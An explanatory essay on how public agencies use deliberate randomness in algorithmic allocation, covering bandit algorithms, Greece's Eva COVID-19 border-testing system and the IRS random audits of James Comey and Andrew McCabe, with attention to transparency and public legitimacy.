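# Deliberate randomness in AI-driven allocation and its legitimacy to the public

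## How systems allocate by chance, and why the results can look like errors

Many public agencies use computer models to help decide who gets a medical test, a tax audit, a school place or a benefit, and some of these systems deliberately leave part of the decision to chance. Suppose an agency has 1,000 places on a job-training programme and 5,000 applicants, whom a model ranks by how much each seems likely to gain. The agency fills 950 places by rank and the other 50 by a random draw among everyone else, because it wants to find out whether the model is wrong about people with low ranks. A woman ranked 970th is not drawn and gets no place, while a man ranked 3,200th is drawn and gets one. There was no mistake in her file, no special merit in his, and no favour from an official.

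Deliberate randomness is chance that someone builds into a decision procedure on purpose, for a stated reason. Its results are hard to tell from favouritism or model error. A model error is a decision that, because of some fault, differs from what the designers meant the system to do or predict. The woman can see only that a weaker candidate got in ahead of her, which any of the three could explain.

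Such a procedure can be called legitimate because people accept it, which a survey can measure, or because they have good reason to accept it, which depends on how it works and what it is for. Evidence of acceptance does not settle whether people have good reason to accept the procedure, since applicants may tolerate a rigged draw if they trust the agency, or resent an honest one if they don't.

### What the draw is for

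The 50 training places are an example of exploration, which means choosing an option that does not look best now in order to learn about it. Exploitation means choosing the option that does look best now. Exploration mostly benefits people who come later. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a burden that future users impose on the current one, since an algorithm would pass over the choice that looks best today only to benefit future users. Agencies face this trade-off with or without an algorithm. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tax authority that only follows old patterns will miss new tax shelters, but one that explores too much wastes its resources. Greece's 2020 border-testing system explored when it tested some travellers partly to learn which groups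 were carrying COVID-19.

A lottery allocates a scarce good by a random draw, with equal or weighted chances. Its purpose is to treat claimants fairly, whether or not anyone learns from it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, mention lotteries for public schools, medical schools and COVID-19 treatments. They contrast their own argument, which is based on individuals' claims to a good, with earlier work on randomness that helps a single decision-maker learn. A partial lottery decides the clearest cases by score and draws lots among the rest. The training scheme works in much the same way, but its draw includes people far down the ranking who have no obvious claim to a place. Including them would be odd if the scheme were meant only to be fair among near-equals, but it makes sense if the agency wants to learn about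 low-ranked applicants.

Agencies also draw random samples just to measure something. A tax authority that audits only suspicious returns learns how often those returns are wrong but nothing about the others. If it audits 400 returns at random and finds 60 understated, it can estimate that 15% of all returns are understated, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The estimate helps the agency and the public that relies on it, but an honest taxpayer who spends a week looking for receipts gets very little from the audit.

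In a randomized pilot, chance decides who gets which version of a policy. Because the groups are alike on average at the start, a later difference in their results is evidence about the policy. Future recipients benefit if the agency acts on that evidence. An ordinary pilot keeps everyone's chances fixed, while an adaptive one raises the chance of getting the version that is doing better. Adaptation needs results that come in gradually. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from a network of researchers on governance, gives the example of a campaign to raise election turnout, where all the results arrive at once, too late to change who gets which version.

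One draw can serve several of these purposes. Henderson and colleagues note that the random part of exploration can also let an agency estimate what its intervention achieves. An agency could therefore describe a draw as fair to applicants when it mainly wanted the data.

### The bandit problem

Computer scientists study exploration through the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payouts and has to find the good ones while playing. The original application, according to Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, was the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. The basic version runs like this:

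1. The algorithm has a fixed set of options and a fixed number of rounds.
2. In each round it picks one option.
3. It receives the result of that option, and no information about what the others would have given.
4. It updates its estimates and picks again.

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options, balancing exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing those that have worked best so far). For a training agency, the options might be types of applicant, and the result might be whether a trainee finds work. For a tax authority, the options might be types of tax return, and the authority can find out what a return conceals only by auditing it.

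The third step causes the trouble. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A procedure that always takes the best-looking option starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it happens to try the worst one first and gets two successes, it may never leave: the estimate for that option settles near 70%, and the other two stay at an untested 50%. Slivkins measures the loss as "regret", the expected total from always playing the best option minus the expected total from the options actually played:

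R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here T is the number of rounds, μ(a) is the average result of option a, aₜ is the option played in round t, and μ\* is the best average available. Getting stuck on the 70% option loses 0.2 successes a round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds, which in a training programme would mean 200 fewer people with jobs.

Several strategies keep a system from settling too early on the option that looks best. Epsilon-greedy picks an option at random a fixed share of the time (ε) and otherwise picks the one that looks best. Thompson sampling draws one plausible success rate for each option from the range the evidence supports and picks the option with the highest draw, so each option's chance of selection equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best. Optimistic scoring adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average and picks the option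 with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the option is tried more often. The standard version, UCB1, uses a margin of √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of trials so far and n is the number for that option.

Russo and colleagues also describe a case in which option A has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, option B 400 times in 1,000, and option C twice in 5. The next choice then has these probabilities, if epsilon is 10% and the optimistic version plans for 3,000 rounds:

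| Strategy | A (600 of 1,000) | B (400 of 1,000) | C (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best-looking option | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Optimistic scoring (UCB1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon-greedy figures follow from a formula in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), which gives the best-looking of k options a probability of 1 − ε + ε/k and each of the others ε/k. Half of epsilon-greedy's trials of B and C go to B, which is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling puts nearly all its exploration into C, where there is still something to learn. The difference in regret can be large. Slivkins proves that regret grows no faster than roughly the two-thirds power of the number of rounds under epsilon-greedy, with epsilon falling over time, and no faster than roughly the square root under UCB1.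 Ignoring constants and logarithms, those bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 over a million rounds. However, the better methods are harder to explain. Under Thompson sampling, a person's chances depend on everything that happened to earlier people, so someone who applied in March may have faced different odds from someone with the same file in June.

The method in the last row of the table does not use chance. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) classes UCB as a deterministic bandit algorithm, meaning that it always makes the same choice given the same history. An algorithm can therefore explore without randomizing, and a system can also randomize without exploring, as a school lottery does. If an agency that runs UCB1 told people it had picked them at random, that would be false.

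A system does not always need to explore, either. Raghavan and colleagues prove that when the people who arrive are varied enough, always choosing the option that looks best does almost as well as any other strategy. Their proof assumes a fairly idealized mathematical model, so an agency cannot assume the result applies to its own system, but the result does put some burden on the agency to show that exploration was necessary. Henderson and colleagues worry about agencies importing methods from online advertising unchanged, because in government results may come late and in batches, and a decision often has to serve several objectives at once.

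### Chances, results and seeds

A person's selection probability is their chance of being selected, as set by the procedure before the draw. In the training example, the woman and the man each had a 50 in 4,050 chance, or about 1.2%, and the 950 people above them had a 100% chance. The woman and the man got different results, but this is not evidence of unfair treatment, since any draw for a scarce good gives different results to people with equal chances.

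The same holds for groups, within limits. Suppose an agency draws 100 winners from 500 women and 500 men, each with a 10% chance. An even split is the most likely result, but in about one fair draw out of three, one sex will get 55 or more places. A 90 to 10 split would almost never happen by chance, and statistical checks can catch faults of that size. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of a visa lottery because a programming fault had made the draw non-random.

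Computers usually make such draws with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from applying a fixed rule to a starting number, the seed. A toy rule multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, and a seed of 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6. Real generators use far larger numbers, but with them too, the same seed always gives the same sequence. An auditor who has the seed, the software and the list of applicants in its original order can rerun the draw and check whether the same names come out. An insider can also exploit this repeatability. If a friend has a 1.2% chance, an official who quietly tries one seed after another will need about 80 attempts, on average, to find one that lets the friend in, and the draw will still pass a rerun. A seed protects applicants only if the agency commits to it in advance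 and nobody with an interest in the result gets to choose it.

### Variation that nobody intended

Chance also enters these systems by accident. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two models for a selective American university. They used the same method but slightly different training data, with one model trained on one past admissions cycle and the other on two. The models performed about equally well on applications outside their training data, but they gave different scores, on a ten-point scale, to 73.2% of 19,545 applicants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likens this sort of arbitrariness to a coin that the developer flips while designing the model.

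Even a single finished model can make different decisions about the same records. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the records and the cut-off score fixed and changed only the precision of the arithmetic. A less precise setting changed 41 of one language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another, all in cases near the cut-off. Of the decisions that changed on either chip, only 38% changed on both. In a larger model, rounding the stored numbers as well raised the share of people selected in an employment task from 45% to 54%.

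The size of the problem varies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that similarly accurate models of reoffending can agree about individuals much more than the theoretical worst case suggests. Human reviewers may also remove some of the effect of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used a virtual coin toss to decide which of the two scores admissions officers saw for each applicant, turning accidental variation into deliberate randomness. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true effect could still be about one point, which would be substantial in a group where only about 4% were admitted. These officers also treated the score as one input among many, a buffer that a system with an automatic cut-off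 would lack.

An applicant can also lose by chance when a system's results vary accidentally. In that case, nobody has given a reason for leaving the outcome to chance or set her probability of selection, and usually nobody knows that chance played a part.

### Telling intended oddities from errors

Suppose a journalist obtains the files of all 1,000 people who won training places. The draw filled 50 of the places, and 40 of those look like wrong choices. The model filled the other 950 and erred on 95. The journalist therefore counts 135 decisions that look wrong. The agency intended 40 of them, about 30%, and the rest are model errors, but she cannot tell from any single file which kind it is.

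The journalist might report an error rate of 13.5%, when the model's own rate is 10%. The agency might reply that the apparent errors came from exploration, and without a record of the draw it could say this about any of them. But if it announced 50 exploratory places, exploration can explain at most 50 of the 135 apparent errors, and at least 85 need another explanation. To tell which are which, the journalist needs a log, written at the time, that shows whether each place was ranked or drawn and with what selection probability. Even then she would miss the woman who came 970th, because the winners' files don't show whom exploration displaced.

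*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) was an early statement of the ethical problem with autonomous experimentation, in which an AI system runs experiments on its users as part of its ordinary operation. Bird and colleagues worried especially about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. Their talk applied three principles from research ethics: protect people's autonomy, minimize the risk to them, and distribute that risk fairly. According to the paper's abstract, some common remedies do not work well for these systems, so Bird and colleagues did not think existing practice would be enough.

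Fair distribution may be the hardest of the three. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some subgroups of patients may carry more of the burden of exploration than others. Careful design cannot always prevent this. Raghavan and colleagues built a simplified example, based on driving directions, in which a standard algorithm serves a minority worse because the majority also uses it. In a slightly different version, the majority's presence helps the minority, and they prove that no algorithm can do well for the minority in both versions.

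Anyone judging a system that allocates by chance therefore has to ask why it uses chance, whether the design fits that reason, who lost out, what the agency told people before and after the draw, and what an outsider could check afterwards. The training agency has a decent reason for using chance. The woman was among those who lost out, for the benefit of later applicants. If the agency told her in the refusal letter only that other candidates were stronger, it misled her. Whether anyone can check the draw depends on what the agency wrote down beforehand, since nobody can work out a selection probability from one person's result.

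## Exploratory COVID-19 testing at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 without enough COVID-19 tests for everyone arriving. Tourism accounts for about a quarter of the country's economic output, according to Medical Xpress (2020), so closed borders were expensive. But Greece's scientific committee had approved only PCR tests, and the machines for them took three to six months to obtain. The government first planned to test arrivals at random, but instead adopted Eva, a bandit algorithm that a small group of researchers built without pay. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* as the first bandit algorithm they know of to run on a national scale in a high-stakes public setting.

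Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October 2020 at all 40 ports of entry. Each day in August and September, it processed forms from about 41,830 households, and health workers carried out about 5,400 tests. Many of the households never arrived, and about 17% of those that did had a test. Tested travellers had to isolate for the 24 to 48 hours that the laboratory needed to process their tests. A tourist from a region with almost no COVID-19 could lose two days of a holiday mainly so that Greece could check whether the region was still safe.

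### The daily loop

Eva repeated the same steps every day:

1. One member of each household filled in a passenger locator form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the household's country and region of origin, its port of entry and destination, and the member's own age group and gender.
2. Eva sorted the households into groups, mostly by country.
3. It estimated the prevalence of infection in each group from the last two weeks of test results.
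4. It decided how many tests each group would get at each port, and picked the households.
5. The results came back after 24 to 48 hours and went into the next estimates.

The answers on the form could have divided travellers into more than 500,000 groups, far too many to estimate an infection rate for each. Once a week, a statistical procedure looked for regions, age groups or genders with clearly more infections than the rest of their country. If Madrid stood out, for example, Eva would split Spain into "Madrid" and "Spain, not Madrid". Over the summer the procedure picked out only a handful of regions and no age groups or genders. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues say they think this was because one person filled in the form for a whole family.

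Estimating prevalence was difficult because only about 2 in 1,000 tests came back positive and some countries sent few travellers. If a country has had 100 tests and one positive, its observed rate is 10 per 1,000, but one test fewer could have made it zero. On the data for 1 September, using the observed rates was less accurate than assuming that nobody from any country was infected. Eva therefore pulled each group's rate towards the average of all groups, and pulled harder where it had less data:

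estimate = [S / (S + n)] × average rate + [n / (S + n)] × observed rate

Here n is the number of recent tests in the group, and S, which Eva calculated from the data, sets how much weight the average gets in the estimate. Suppose the average is 2 per 1,000 and S is 200. The country with one positive in 100 tests gets an estimate of 4.7 per 1,000. A country with 50 positives in 5,000 tests has the same observed rate, 10 per 1,000, but its estimate is 9.7 because the larger number of tests is stronger evidence for that rate.

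### Why Eva tested groups that looked safe

Eva used only about the last two weeks of test results, because prevalence changed quickly. If it had tested only the riskiest groups, it would soon have had no usable data on the others and could have missed an outbreak in one of them.

Published statistics could not have supplied the missing information. Bastani and colleagues tried to predict, from each country's reported cases, deaths and tests, whether more than 0.5% of its travellers were infected. Four of their five models did barely better than guessing, and the fifth, which also allowed for country-specific factors, did only somewhat better. The models were judged against Eva's estimates, so errors in those estimates would make any model look worse than it was. Still, the statistics came late (typically by nine days for reported cases) and described whole populations, while Greece needed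 to know about people who go on holiday during a pandemic. The case for exploring was therefore much stronger here than in systems where useful data arrive without it.

To decide how much to explore, Eva gave each group a score called an optimistic Gittins index. A Gittins index counts both what an option should yield now and what learning about it could yield later. The exact index is hard to compute, so the optimistic version assumes that a short trial would reveal the group's true prevalence. Eva looked one day ahead, which makes the index λ the solution of this equation:

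λ = (1 − γ) × m + γ × E[max(λ, θ)]

In the equation, m is the group's estimated prevalence, θ is its unknown true prevalence, E is the average over the values of θ that the evidence supports, and γ is the weight on the future. The index is the prevalence a perfectly understood group would need to be an equally good use of a test.

Suppose Greece knows that group A has 3 infections per 1,000, while group B is equally likely to have none or 4. B's estimated rate is 2, so B looks safer. With γ at 0.9, A's index is 3 and B's is 3.6, so Eva would test someone from B first. If B turns out to have no infections, Greece loses little and can go back to testing A.

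Bastani and colleagues preferred the Gittins index to Thompson sampling, which would also have explored, partly because the index gives each group a single fixed risk score that officials could inspect. Thompson sampling would have allocated tests using random draws, which were harder to show or explain.

Chance therefore decided only which households were tested, not how many tests each group got. In the last step, a computer picked households at random from each group at each port. If 200 households from one group were due at Corfu and Eva had assigned them 24 tests, each had a 12% chance of being selected. The same group could face different odds elsewhere, because each port had its own testing capacity. On one day that Bastani and colleagues chart, the group with the lowest estimated risk got a large number of tests simply because its members were arriving at a port with spare capacity.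 This would have looked like an error to anyone who knew only the risk estimates.

The designers also adjusted Eva so that every group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number they thought necessary to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. This minimum is fairly low, because 500 tests would find no infections about 8% of the time in a group with a prevalence of 0.5%.

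After an early spike, about 40% of tests went to travellers who were not among the day's riskiest by Eva's estimates. Port limits probably account for some of that share. The average estimated prevalence among tested travellers was about 20% lower than if Eva had always chosen those with the highest estimates, which roughly indicates the immediate loss from exploring. The gap is modest because most exploratory tests went to medium-risk groups.

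### Tests still in the laboratory

Eva had to allocate a whole day's tests just after midnight, when many results from the previous two days were still missing. If it had ranked groups by an index that changes only when results arrive, the same uncertain group would have stayed at the top all day, and Eva would have kept assigning it tests long after the pending ones were enough to resolve the uncertainty.

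The designers solved this by counting each test as soon as Eva assigned it, as if it had returned its expected result. For a group with an estimated prevalence of 2 per 1,000, each pending test counted as 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces its uncertainty. If Eva's evidence on the group was equivalent to 1,000 tests, another 1,000 pending tests would cut the standard deviation from about 1.4 per 1,000 to 1.0. The group's index then falls, and the next test goes to another group.

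Bastani and colleagues computed the allocation for 1 September with and without the update. Without it, the algorithm would have tested more than half of arrivals from a group with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a group with 2.89 per 1,000. With it, the algorithm tested nearly everyone from the riskier group and a very small share of the safer one. The version without the update would have missed infections needlessly, even though all its tests could have been described as exploration.

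### How many more infections Eva found

Greece knew how many infections Eva had found, but not how many another policy would have found, because that policy would have tested different people. Bastani and colleagues estimated that number by inverse propensity weighting, which scales the infections found in each group according to how likely the other policy would have been to test that group.

Suppose 1,000 households arrive from a risky group and 9,000 from a safer one. Eva allocates tests to 80% of the risky group, which detect 8 infections, and to 10% of the safer group, which detect 3. Allocating the same 1,700 tests at random would cover 17% of each group and detect about 1.7 infections in the risky group (8 × 17/80) and 5.1 in the safer one (3 × 17/10), or 6.8 in total. Eva's total of 11 would be about 1.6 times as many.

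This works only because a computer picked households at random within each group, so the tested households were on average like the untested ones. It also needs some tests in every group, because weighting can't produce an estimate for a group with no tests. Eva's deliberate randomness and its exploration therefore both helped make it possible to evaluate Eva. Border guards tested another 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative, and Bastani and colleagues excluded those tests.

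The table shows how many infections each alternative would have found with the same number of tests, as a share of the number Eva found. The policies in the last three rows test travellers in proportion to a published statistic for their country.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 73.4% (±11.0) |
| Cases per head | 69.0% (±9.4) | 91.5% (±11.7) |
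| Deaths per head | 72.7% (±10.6) | 88.8% (±10.5) |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 87.1% (±10.4) |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on country statistics would have. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer travelers arrived and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%.

The peak-season advantage over random testing looks solid. If the margins in the table are standard errors, its 95% range runs from about 1.4 to 2.7 times, and Bastani and colleagues calculated the margins cautiously. The advantage over country statistics is less certain. In the peak season, the advantage over the share of positive tests is only just larger than the margin of error, and in October none of the three differences is larger than the margin.

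Greece did not record how many untested travellers arrived, so Bastani and colleagues' estimates also assume that selected households failed to turn up at the same rate as others in their group. That seems reasonable, since travellers got their codes only on the day of arrival. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta themselves call random testing a weak benchmark. The country-statistics policies had an advantage in the comparison because they used figures that others had cleaned up afterwards. But they spread tests in proportion to each statistic, and a government might have found a better way to use the same figures.

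The people who evaluated Eva had also built it or advised on it. One was an unpaid adviser to the Greek government, and five sat on its COVID-19 taskforce. They disclosed these roles and published their code, but the detailed data stayed with the government.

The biggest gap in the evidence on exploration is that none of these comparisons isolates its effect. They show that Greece did better by learning from its own test results than by testing at random or relying on foreign statistics, but not how a version of Eva that always put tests where its estimates were highest would have done over the summer. The argument that such a version would have missed new outbreaks is convincing, but it is based on how the system works, and nobody measured the effect.

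### Persuading officials

Some of the designers' collaborators at first thought exploratory tests were wasteful, because with 5,400 tests a day, each one given to a safe-looking group was one fewer for a group known to be risky. Bastani and colleagues responded with a chart on the officials' dashboard that showed each group's estimated prevalence with a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lay. A group might have a low estimate but an interval that included dangerously high prevalence, and officials could see that only more tests would narrow it. A second chart showed how many arrivals from each group Eva had selected for testing.

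Bastani and colleagues also designed the algorithm to keep officials' trust. They wanted its estimates to move in ways an epidemiologist would expect, so they tested a popular but opaque machine-learning method by adding one invented positive case from one country. The estimate for a second, unrelated country fell by 81%, and a third country's rose by 504%. The estimate that fell had been above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules. They chose their simpler method partly to avoid having to explain such swings.

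The officials seem to have accepted exploration for a good reason, which was also the real reason for the tests. However, this account comes from the designers, who met Greece's COVID-19 committee twice a week and could answer any objections. Travellers had no dashboard or meetings, so we can't infer from the officials' trust whether travellers trusted the system.

### What travellers heard

The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs told travellers to complete the form at least 24 hours before entering the country, and said they would receive a QR code at midnight on the day of arrival. Border staff scanned the code to see whether to test them. Official rules from late July, which Greek City Times reproduced, stated that travellers "may be subject to random testing upon arrival". Aegean Airlines also told passengers, in *Passenger Locator Form (PLF) for international arrivals in Greece*, that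 the code would identify them for a "random Covid-19 test".

The tests were only partly random. A group's estimated risk largely determined how many of its households were tested, and chance determined which ones. On 1 September, a traveller from the riskiest group in the designers' example was almost certain to be picked, so telling her that the test was random would have misled her.

Fuller explanations were available, at least in Greek. The health news site News4Health published an explanation that Eva was meant both to find likely carriers and to sample travellers in order to monitor all countries and regions. A tourist reading an airline's instructions in English would probably not have seen it.

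The government would have found it hard to tell a traveller whether her own test was exploratory, because Eva's index combined present risk and future learning in one number and the system did not label tests as one or the other. The designers worked out the 40% figure afterwards. But the government could have given every tested household a short, true explanation: "We are testing 12% of the households arriving here today from your region, and a computer picked yours at random." It could have added that some of these tests were for tracking the virus in places that looked safe.

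There is very little evidence of what travellers thought. In one comment on the travel news site GTP Headlines (2020), apparently from that July, a reader reasonably asked why Greece did not tell passengers before they boarded that it had selected them. The government did think about how Eva would come across. Bastani told WBUR, in *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022), that "they" had wanted a feminine name that would inspire trust. Such a name may help people accept a system without giving them a reason to accept it.

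### Profiling, privacy and openness

Eva treated people differently because of where they came from. Besides using it to choose whom to test, officials used its estimates when deciding which countries' travelers would need a negative test before departure. They applied this rule to ten countries over the summer, which cut arrivals from those countries by an estimated 39%.

When WBUR asked about discrimination, Bastani replied that an algorithm that uses test results could reduce bias, since people often suspect groups for reasons the data do not support. Exploration strengthens this argument, because a system that tests only the groups it rates as high-risk will find most of its infections there, and its ratings will seem correct. Eva kept collecting data that could show a group's risk was lower or higher than estimated. But accurate estimates do not settle whether it is fair to make a healthy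 person isolate because others from the same region were infected. The case for doing so is that there was an emergency and the burden was short.

To protect privacy, the designers left out questions that might have helped prediction but seemed too invasive, such as occupation. They had no access to personal data themselves, and they recognised that removing names does not guarantee anonymity: if only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese island of Gozo on a given day, anyone with the airline's passenger list could work out her test result. The government kept the forms, which also held contact details. Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues (2021), in *Automating COVID responses*, report that it later found another use for the data, signing a €73,000 contract with the consultancy PwC in December 2020 for a tool to extract findings from it.

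The sharpest criticism came from the Hellenic Union of Computer Scientists. On 9 November 2020, two days after Greece went back into lockdown, it published *Δέκα κρίσιμα ερωτήματα για τον αλγόριθμο EVA* (2020), which asked ten questions about Eva and access to epidemiological data. The designers replied, but five days after its first statement the union published a second, *Διευκρινίσεις σχετικά με τον αλγόριθμο EVA και τα ερωτήματα που παραμένουν* (2020), saying that questions remained. According to Appelman and colleagues, the union objected that the government had adopted Eva without open procurement or prior evaluation, and that no scientific paper had described the algorithm. Appelman and colleagues add that a public consultation or a pilot period could have built trust. The designers did use data from a pilot before the full launch, but this could not reassure outsiders because they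 had no results to look at.

In December, the deputy minister Nikos Hardalias answered opposition questions in Parliament. According to Greece's General Secretariat for Civil Protection (2020), he explained how Eva worked and released the scientists' CVs. He also denied that tourism had caused the autumn wave. The designers' figures cannot settle that dispute because they cover only infections found at the border, not the spread from infected travellers who entered undetected.

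In 2021, after the tourist season had ended, the designers published their evaluation, along with the code and totals of arrivals and tests for each country and port over two-day periods. Outsiders can use those totals to check whether Greece tested some countries' travellers more than others, but not whether the computer picked a particular household by chance.

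## The random tax audits of two former FBI leaders

The New York Times reported in *Comey and McCabe, two Trump foes, both faced intensive IRS audits* (6 July 2022) that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had put two prominent opponents of Donald Trump through the same rare kind of audit. James Comey was director of the FBI until Trump fired him in 2017, during an investigation into links between Russia and Trump's election campaign. His deputy, Andrew McCabe, then ran the bureau for several months, and the Justice Department fired him in 2018. Trump accused both men of treason. The IRS began auditing Comey's 2017 tax return in November 2019 and McCabe's 2019 return in October 2021. Neither man knew about the other's audit until a reporter told him.

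In its letters to the two men and their wives, the IRS said it had selected their returns "at random for a compliance research examination". By the newspaper's count, it picked about 5,000 of 153 million returns for 2017, or 1 in 30,600, and about 8,000 of 154 million for 2019, or 1 in 19,250. John Koskinen, a former head of the IRS, compared selection to a lightning strike and said that nobody needed to be anti-Trump to find a second strike in the same area suspicious. Charles Rettig, a Trump appointee, ran the IRS when both audits began.

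Politicians of both parties wanted an investigation. Richard Neal, the Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversees the IRS, said the audits reeked "of political targeting" (Gillman, 2022, *Were FBI Directors Comey and McCabe Targeted for IRS Audits?*). The day after the story appeared, Rettig asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, to investigate. That November, Trump's former chief of staff John Kelly alleged that Trump had wanted to "get the IRS on" both men, which Trump denied (Axios, 2022, *John Kelly says Trump wanted to "get the IRS on" James Comey*). Kelly's allegation, if true, would show that Trump had a motive, but not that anyone at the IRS acted on it. It is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for almost anyone in the executive branch to ask the IRS to audit someone.

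### Why the IRS audits people at random

The audits were part of the National Research Program, which the IRS set up in 2000 to measure how well people comply with tax law. The IRS uses the results to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay, and to update the formula that picks returns for ordinary audits. The same data could train a machine-learning model to pick those returns. Nina Olson, a former national taxpayer advocate, told Curry in *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits* that without random audits the agency would have to rely on opinion and conjecture, which would bias its choice of whom to audit.

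The audits that provide this knowledge are a heavy burden on the people selected. An ordinary audit covers part of a return, while a research audit covers all of it. Comey's took the IRS agent at least 50 working hours and cost the family $5,000 in accountant's fees. He gave the IRS a family Christmas card with a photograph to prove that he had the children he had claimed as dependants. The audit found that the Comeys had overpaid, and they got back $347. McCabe owed a small amount. The IRS also picks people who are not rich. Keith Fogg, a former IRS lawyer, recalls in Harvard Law School's *the odds are long but not impossible* that his first client at the school's tax clinic was a part-time school bus driver selected for a research audit.

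The IRS suspended an earlier version of the programme in the mid-1990s because of the burden. *Congress to Grill IRS Chief on Audits of Former FBI Officials* (Shaw, 2022) reports that the national taxpayer advocate's office has called the people audited "guinea pigs". The office proposed compensating those whose returns need no change, and waiving tax, interest and penalties for people who clearly did not intend to evade tax. Compensation seems fair, since the person audited gets almost none of the benefit.

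A random audit programme that exempts nobody will sometimes select a president's enemies. The IRS could have avoided the scandal by leaving prominent people out of the draw, but Olson thought it would be indefensible to exempt politically sensitive people while auditing everyone else. Exempting them would also make the sample less representative.

### How the draw works

Most of what the public knows about the draw comes from TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). For the 2017 and 2019 returns, it worked like this:

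1. Before the filing season, IRS researchers divided the expected returns into 88 strata, or non-overlapping groups, by features such as the amount of income and whether any came from a business.
2. They set a sampling rate for each stratum by dividing the number of returns they wanted by the number they expected.
3. They gave a contractor a seed, from which a computer generated 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1.
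4. Each week, the program sorted the new returns by taxpayer number and gave each one the next random number in the file.
5. It selected a return if its random number was at or below the rate for its stratum.

TIGTA gives the example of a return that gets the number 0.00085231. In the stratum with the highest selection rate for 2017, 0.0072271, the IRS would audit that taxpayer because the number is below the rate. In a stratum with a middling rate of 0.0002071, the IRS would not audit a taxpayer with the same number.

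| Stratum | Returns wanted, 2017 | Returns expected, 2017 | Chance, 2017 | Chance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance | 1,118 | 65,617,400 | 1 in 58,692 | 1 in 65,005 |
| Medium chance | 134 | 646,937 | 1 in 4,828 | 1 in 4,410 |
| Highest chance | 337 | 46,630 | 1 in 138 | 1 in 202 |

People with high incomes had a higher chance of an audit, partly because the IRS was more interested in them and partly because there are fewer of them. The letters were therefore true but incomplete, because they gave no indication that one taxpayer's chance could be 425 times another's. The newspaper's 1 in 30,600 was an average over all these groups, so it is not a good estimate of Comey's chance.

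### How unlikely the two audits were

The most widely spread figure, 1 in 82 million, came from a second New York Times article. Multiplying the two men's single-year chances gives 1 in 589 million instead. The partisan blog Daily Kos, in *James Comey and Andrew McCabe were audited by the IRS*, quotes the newspaper's exact figure as 1 in 82,072,872, which is about 1 in 9,059 multiplied by itself. The newspaper probably used 1 in 9,059 as each man's chance of being picked at some point over several years. As Gillman noted, the figure holds only if the IRS gives all taxpayers the same chance of being picked, which it does not.

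Comey and McCabe had probably moved into sampling strata with much higher chances of an audit. Hot Air's *Those suspicious IRS audits of Comey and McCabe* (2022) quotes Washington Post reporting that Comey wrote two lucrative books and gave paid speeches after leaving the FBI, while McCabe became a CNN analyst. Tax experts told the Post that such income made them far more likely to be picked than when they earned government salaries. Mark Mazur, who once ran the IRS research office, also guessed that Comey was in a small class of taxpayers.

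If each man was in the stratum with the highest chance of selection for his year, the chance that the original draws would pick Comey for 2017 and McCabe for 2019 was 1/138 × 1/202, or about 1 in 28,000. If both were in the medium strata in the table, it was about 1 in 21 million. Nobody outside the IRS knows which strata they were in.

The IRS was short of auditors, so it then cut the 2017 sample from 11,581 to 4,000 and the 2019 sample from 10,954 to 4,000. If it did so at random, with everyone in each sample equally likely to be kept, the chance that both men were selected falls to about 1 in 220,000 for the most likely strata. The chance may have been slightly higher, about 1 in 180,000, because the IRS went on auditing 862 people it had dropped from the 2017 sample.

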